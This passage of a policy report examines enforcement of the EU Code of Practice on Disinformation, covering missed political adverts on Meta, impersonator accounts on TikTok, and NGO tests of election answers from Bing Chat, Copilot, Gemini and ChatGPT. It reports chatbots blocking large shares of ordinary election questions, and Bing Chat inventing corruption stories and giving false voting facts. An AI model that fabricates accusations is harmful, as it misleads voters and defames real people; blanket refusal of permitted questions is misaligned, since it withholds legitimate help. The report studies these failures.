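This estimate is compatible with Meta's own report for the first half of 2024. Meta counted 4.4 million adverts that it had removed for breaking any of its rules, while AI Forensics looked for political adverts that Meta had missed.

AI Forensics filed its findings under the Code's section on political advertising but did not name a commitment. The closest commitments, which Meta had accepted, are to label political adverts and identify their sponsors. The group instead asked the Commission to open proceedings against Meta under the DSA. The Commission did so on 30 April 2024, partly over deceptive adverts and disinformation, though the timing doesn't prove that the study was the reason.

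One pro-Russian campaign in the study reached more than 38 million users in France and Germany, and Meta did not identify most of its adverts as political in time. AI Forensics links the campaign to Doppelganger, an operation EU DisinfoLab exposed in September 2022. Doppelganger copied the websites of well-known news outlets, including Germany's *Bild* and Britain's *Guardian*, filled the copies with false articles and spread them through adverts and fake accounts. Meta announced in September 2022 that it had taken the network down, but the network's adverts were still running in 2024.

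Platforms agree under commitment 14 to combat tactics that include cloned sites and impersonation. Commitment 16 requires them to warn each other about operations that spread across several services. Neither commitment requires platforms to stop every campaign, so Doppelganger's return shows the limits of Meta's enforcement but does not by itself prove a breach. Non-profits also share warnings, through the Counter Disinformation Network, which Alliance4Europe coordinates.

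The adverts reached 38 million people, but that figure doesn't measure how many believed them. In *Access or Exit Democracy?* (2025), Democracy Reporting International cautions that influence operations "should not be overestimated", because they remain limited in number.

### Impersonators on TikTok

During elections, non-profits and fact-checkers that have signed the Code can alert platforms to urgent problems through the Rapid Response System. The platform reviews each alert under its own rules and decides what to do.

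Democracy Reporting International has used the system mainly to report what it calls "murky accounts" on TikTok. These look like the official pages of politicians or parties but are not, and they aren't labelled as fan or parody accounts. Its *Code of Practice on Disinformation* report for 2024 counts 231 such accounts, of which TikTok acted on 159. According to its next report, it flagged 606 more in the first half of 2025 around elections in Germany, Romania and Poland, and TikTok removed 414. That is just over two-thirds in both periods. The group's later review of five elections in 2024 and 2025 gives different totals, with 735 accounts and a removal rate of 78.9 per cent. Its summary does not explain the difference.

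The removals suggest that most of the alerts were sound by TikTok's own standards. They also show that hundreds of accounts that broke its rules stayed online during campaigns until an outside group reported them. They don't show how many other such accounts there were, so they neither confirm nor refute TikTok's very low estimate of its fake accounts. Some of the accounts TikTok left up may have belonged to genuine supporters, who have a right to campaign.

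The group looked at accounts supporting parties across the political spectrum and found that many backed the far right. In Germany, 69 per cent promoted the Alternative for Germany (AfD). The group itself linked this work to the Code, presenting it under commitments 14 and 16 in its 2024 report. TikTok's staff met the group in Berlin in August 2024 to discuss the findings. The group's recommendations included compulsory verified badges for political accounts in the EU.

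In 2024, Democracy Reporting International also reported finding political adverts on TikTok, which bans them, but did not say how many. Such cases support its argument that platforms that ban political adverts should still report on how they enforce the ban.

The group's complaint about YouTube concerns only measure 22.7. In September 2024, it told Google that YouTube had signed up to this measure but had failed to use information panels and labels identifying sources against disinformation during the European election campaign.

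Another of its studies examined what platforms recommend, which is more relevant to the DSA's rules on election risks than to a particular promise in the Code. Before the 2025 German election, researchers set up five user profiles with different political views on TikTok and Instagram. TikTok showed them more political videos than Instagram did, and gave the profiles that leaned towards the AfD or the left-wing populist BSW far more videos matching their views. Five profiles are too few to establish a general bias.

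The Commission is examining similar questions itself. On 17 December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election, the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok over its policies on political adverts and the risk that its recommendations could be manipulated. It said it had drawn on declassified Romanian intelligence and third-party reports.

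## Do the signatories' chatbots give voters correct information?

The signatories' chatbots do not reliably give voters correct information. Between 2023 and 2025, non-profits asked chatbots from Microsoft and Google, both signatories, about elections, and each time some of the answers were wrong or misleading. The companies' own products generated these errors, unlike false posts on Facebook or TikTok, which users write. The Code is poorly suited to such errors because the signatories finished it in June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT made chatbots popular.

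### Bing Chat and three elections in 2023

The largest of these tests concerned Bing Chat, which Microsoft launched in February 2023 and renamed Copilot later that year. It combined OpenAI's language model GPT-4 with Bing's search results, so it could use and cite current web pages. *Generative AI and elections* (AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, 2023) tested the chatbot's answers to questions about the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse on 8 October 2023 and the Swiss federal election on 22 October.

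Academics and journalists helped write questions that a voter might type, such as how to vote, who was standing and what the polls showed. From 21 August to 2 October, automated browsers with German and Swiss internet addresses submitted the questions to Bing Chat in its default setting. The team had written 3,515 prompts but ran only 867 because Bing's defences against automated access kept interrupting the work. It repeated many of them and collected 5,759 conversations. Thirteen coders classified 1,374 of these.

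The coders classed an answer as an error if it contained any factual error, even if it also contained a warning. They classed an answer without errors as evasive if the chatbot refused to answer, changed the subject, challenged the question or warned that the information might be incomplete, and as accurate otherwise. They classed 420 answers (31 per cent) as errors, 538 (39 per cent) as evasive and 416 (30 per cent) as accurate. One passage of the study swaps the percentages for errors and accurate answers, but the counts match the percentages given here.

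| Answers | Number coded | Accurate | Evasive | With errors | Errors, leaving out evasive answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In German | 792 | 28% | 35% | 37% | 57% |
| In French | 323 | 19% | 58% | 24% | 56% |
| In English | 259 | 52% | 28% | 20% | 28% |
| On Bavaria | 359 | 42% | 31% | 27% | 39% |
| On Hesse | 271 | 51% | 16% | 34% | 40% |
| On Switzerland | 744 | 17% | 51% | 31% | 64% |
| All | 1,374 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 50% |

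Bing Chat seems to do better in French than in German only because it evaded most of the French questions. More than half of the answers it did give in either language contained errors, twice the rate in English. Part of this gap may come from what the questions were about, because the researchers asked questions in French only about Switzerland, where Bing Chat did worst.

Many errors concerned basic facts. Bing Chat often named Volker Bouffier as the conservatives' leading candidate in Hesse, although he had retired from politics more than a year earlier. The researchers asked 13 times who was standing in Hesse, and about a fifth of the answers were right. A correct answer on 24 August came between wrong ones. Answers to questions asked daily did not improve as the elections approached.

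When the researchers asked for the latest polls in Bavaria, 3 of 12 answers were right. Some of the wrong figures came with a link to a news outlet or polling institute that had published the right ones, so a reader might blame the source. The Free Voters had gained support after allegations that their leader, Hubert Aiwanger, had distributed an antisemitic leaflet at school, but one answer reported that the party had lost support.

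Bing Chat also invented scandals. When the researchers asked why a Swiss member of parliament faced corruption allegations, it made up a story about payments from a lobby group for drug companies that wanted cannabis medicines legalised. Whenever they repeated a question of this kind, the story changed. Because the question assumed that there were allegations, the result shows that Bing Chat would make up details to fit a false premise, but not that it would accuse a politician unprompted. A voter who has heard a rumour might well ask such a question.

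The percentages depend heavily on which questions the team asked and how often. Two questions produced 174 of the 744 Swiss answers, and one of them asked who would be elected to the Swiss government later that year, which nobody could know. In most cases only one coder judged an answer, and a second helped if the first could not decide. The 31 per cent therefore fairly measures how Bing Chat handled these questions, but not how often it misled real voters.

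### What Microsoft fixed

Shortly before the Bavarian and Hessian elections, AlgorithmWatch sent Microsoft six of the prompts that had produced bad answers. Microsoft replied that accurate election information was "essential for democracy", that Bing Chat now based its answers on the top search results, and that it had corrected some of the examples. It also recommended a stricter setting called "Precise" for sensitive topics, but did not make it the default.

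In November, the researchers repeated the six prompts at least twice each and added 14 that Microsoft had not seen. Two answers about the Bavarian polls now gave the right figures. Bing Chat also described the Aiwanger affair correctly, whereas an earlier answer had described the antisemitic leaflet as one about coronavirus vaccines. Before the Swiss election, it had recommended four Telegram channels, three of them extremist or leaning towards extremism. It now declined to recommend any, and replied in English to a question in German.

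But two of three answers about corruption allegations still contained invented stories, and the lists of Swiss candidates were still wrong, even though Microsoft had received both questions. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics concluded that the company was "unable or unwilling" to fix the problem. The retest took place after the elections and was too small to show whether the overall error rate had changed. Its results suggest that Microsoft corrected particular topics, partly by blocking them, but did not stop the chatbot from inventing information.

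The two groups also objected that the election safeguards Microsoft announced that November, such as watermarks for AI-generated images, dealt with content that other people make. In a later report under the Code, Microsoft described a pilot that let users add credentials to their own authentic content, which would not correct a false answer from Bing's chatbot either.

### The 2024 European elections

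Democracy Reporting International's *Are Chatbots misinforming us about the European Elections?* (2024) tested four chatbots before the European elections of June 2024, using ten questions in each of ten languages (100 per chatbot).

| Chatbot | Wrong | Partly wrong or incomplete | Acceptable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 12 | 15 | 73 | 0 |
| Gemini (Google) | 12 | 15 | 39 | 34 |
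| ChatGPT 3.5 (OpenAI) | 5 | 16 | 70 | 9 |
| ChatGPT 4 (OpenAI) | 2 | 18 | 78 | 2 |

Copilot and Gemini each gave 27 wrong or partly wrong answers. Gemini answered only 66 questions, so 41 per cent of its answers were at least partly wrong. The grading was lenient, because a vague answer counted as acceptable if it contained nothing false.

The chatbots mostly stayed neutral when asked which party to support, but they had many problems with questions about voting procedure. Gemini gave a wrong election date in four languages. Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT 4 all explained how to vote by post in Portugal, where this was not possible. As with the corruption question, the researchers had sometimes included a false premise to see whether the chatbots would correct it.

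Google promised to restrict Gemini's answers on elections, and the group tested the chatbots again on 22 and 24 May. This time it asked each chatbot five questions about procedure in the same ten languages, for a total of 50 questions per chatbot. According to Democracy Reporting International's *When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation* (2024), Gemini declined all 50 and referred users to Google Search. Copilot gave 11 wrong or partly wrong answers, compared with 21 in the first test. ChatGPT 4 gave 14, and the newer GPT-4o gave 12.

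Copilot improved almost entirely because it refused to answer more questions. In April, it answered all 50 questions on procedure and got 42 per cent of them wrong or partly wrong. In May, it answered only 30, and 37 per cent of those answers had errors. One German answer on how to contest the election result gave an authority and a deadline from an article about company elections for staff representatives.

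Copilot's refusals depended largely on the language of the prompt. AI Forensics states in its Code report for April to July 2024 that Copilot blocked 90 per cent of English prompts about the European elections but only 28 per cent of German ones. Gemini blocked 98 per cent of prompts in the same study, although Google had not added the safeguard to the version for software developers. These figures do not measure the accuracy of the answers the chatbots gave.

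Democracy Reporting International considers it responsible for chatbots to refuse to answer, because a voter who gets no answer will look elsewhere. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics were less satisfied with refusals and complained that Bing Chat often could not name the candidates. The case for refusal is strongest on deadlines and voting rules, because following a link to the electoral authority takes voters only a few seconds, while a wrong answer could lose them their vote. The free-speech objection is also weaker for chatbots than for posts, since a chatbot that declines a question removes nothing a user has written.

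### Misinformation or disinformation?

Democracy Reporting International called the chatbots' false answers "misinformation" in April but "disinformation" in May, arguing that a company that knows about false answers and fails to act "knowingly accepts" their spread.

"Negligence" would describe the group's complaint better than "disinformation", which the Code's preamble defines as false or misleading content that someone spreads "with an intention to deceive or secure economic or political gain". Microsoft and OpenAI knew that their chatbots made mistakes, but that isn't the same as wanting voters to believe those mistakes. The companies profit from their chatbots, but they gain nothing from a wrong registration deadline. Microsoft had also blocked some questions, and OpenAI had added a disclaimer to some answers.

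The change of word makes no difference to whether the Code applies, since the Code covers misinformation too.

### Do wrong answers breach the Code?

Judging by these tests, the signatories' chatbots probably do not give voters correct information. More than half of the coded Bing Chat answers concern Switzerland, which is outside the European Economic Area and so not covered by the Code. The results for Bavaria and Hesse alone are similar, with errors in 187 of 630 answers, or about 30 per cent. It is harder to say whether any of the Code's commitments requires a chatbot to be accurate.

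Commitment 15 covers signatories that run AI systems and "disseminate AI-generated and manipulated content through their services", with deepfakes as the example. They promise to take account of the transparency duties and banned manipulative practices in the EU's AI Act, still a proposal in 2022, and to have policies against those practices. A chatbot that gives the wrong election date by mistake does not break any of these promises.

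In April 2024, Democracy Reporting International wrote that chatbots' errors contradicted the Code, citing its commitment to safe design (commitment 18). But that commitment is meant to reduce "viral propagation", and a chatbot answers one person at a time. Bing has never accepted measure 18.1, which deals with viral spread and suggests testing products in advance. Measure 18.2 supports the claim better because it requires signatories to adopt and enforce policies that limit the spread of harmful false or misleading information.

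Microsoft's Code report for January to June 2023 lists Bing as signed up to both measures of commitment 15. The Bing Chat safeguards described under that commitment include tests before launch, filters and a notice that users are dealing with AI. Under measure 18.2, Microsoft argues that generated content poses "no risk of viral spread" on Bing because users can't post it there. It adds that Bing may withhold answers its systems flag as potentially misleading, or send the user to ordinary search results. The report has separate chapters on Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine, but none on elections.

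Microsoft is right about viral spread, but that does little to protect voters, because thousands of people can each receive a wrong answer without anyone sharing it. The Bing Chat study began after the period the report covers, so it can't show that the report was false, but it does show that the safeguards missed many errors soon afterwards. Measure 18.2 sets no acceptable error rate, so Microsoft could still argue that it had a policy and enforced it imperfectly.

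In January 2025, Bing withdrew from commitment 15, as part of a cut from 75 measures to 33 by Democracy Reporting International's count. Microsoft explains in Bing's new subscription that Bing does not "disseminate" content in the sense of the commitment, and offers to work on a better wording. The explanation is weak, because Bing had reported on its chatbot under the same wording in 2023. Bing kept measure 18.2 but dropped 18.3, on research into disinformation and safe design. The same subscription applies to Bing's report for July to December 2025, Microsoft's *EU Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026).

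The Code is even harder to apply to the other chatbots. Google's subscriptions cover Search, YouTube and its advertising business, but Gemini is not on Democracy Reporting International's list of subscribed services. OpenAI does not appear to be a signatory. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok were the only companies with very large services to renew their subscriptions in January 2025. If OpenAI has not signed, ChatGPT's errors can't breach the Code, even though Copilot used OpenAI's technology.

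AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics assessed Bing Chat under the DSA rather than the Code, and dismissed voluntary codes as "toothless". Bing counts as a very large search engine under the DSA. They noted that its first transparency report under that law, from November 2023, mentioned Bing Chat once and set out no plan for election risks. *Microsoft's Bing Chat* (Helming, 2023) reports that the Commission called the findings highly relevant to the DSA and reserved the right to act. By April 2024, the Commission had asked several large platforms and search engines how they were handling false AI-generated answers about elections.

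The DSA is the better basis for a complaint because its duties apply whether or not content goes viral or a company has subscribed to a measure. But a wrong answer does not automatically breach the DSA, because the Commission would have to show that Microsoft failed to assess the risk properly or to take reasonable steps against it.

### The 2025 German election

Before the German election of February 2025, Democracy Reporting International put 22 questions in German and English to two versions of ChatGPT and to Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Perplexity. Its Code report for January to June 2025 describes some progress. Chatbots now declined some questions or referred users to electoral authorities and voting-advice tools, as the group and the Commission had recommended. Some answers were still misleading or incomplete, but the report gives no error rates to compare with those of 2024.

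AI models have become far more capable since then. Someone would have to ask the chatbots the 2024 questions again to find out whether they now give European voters more accurate answers.
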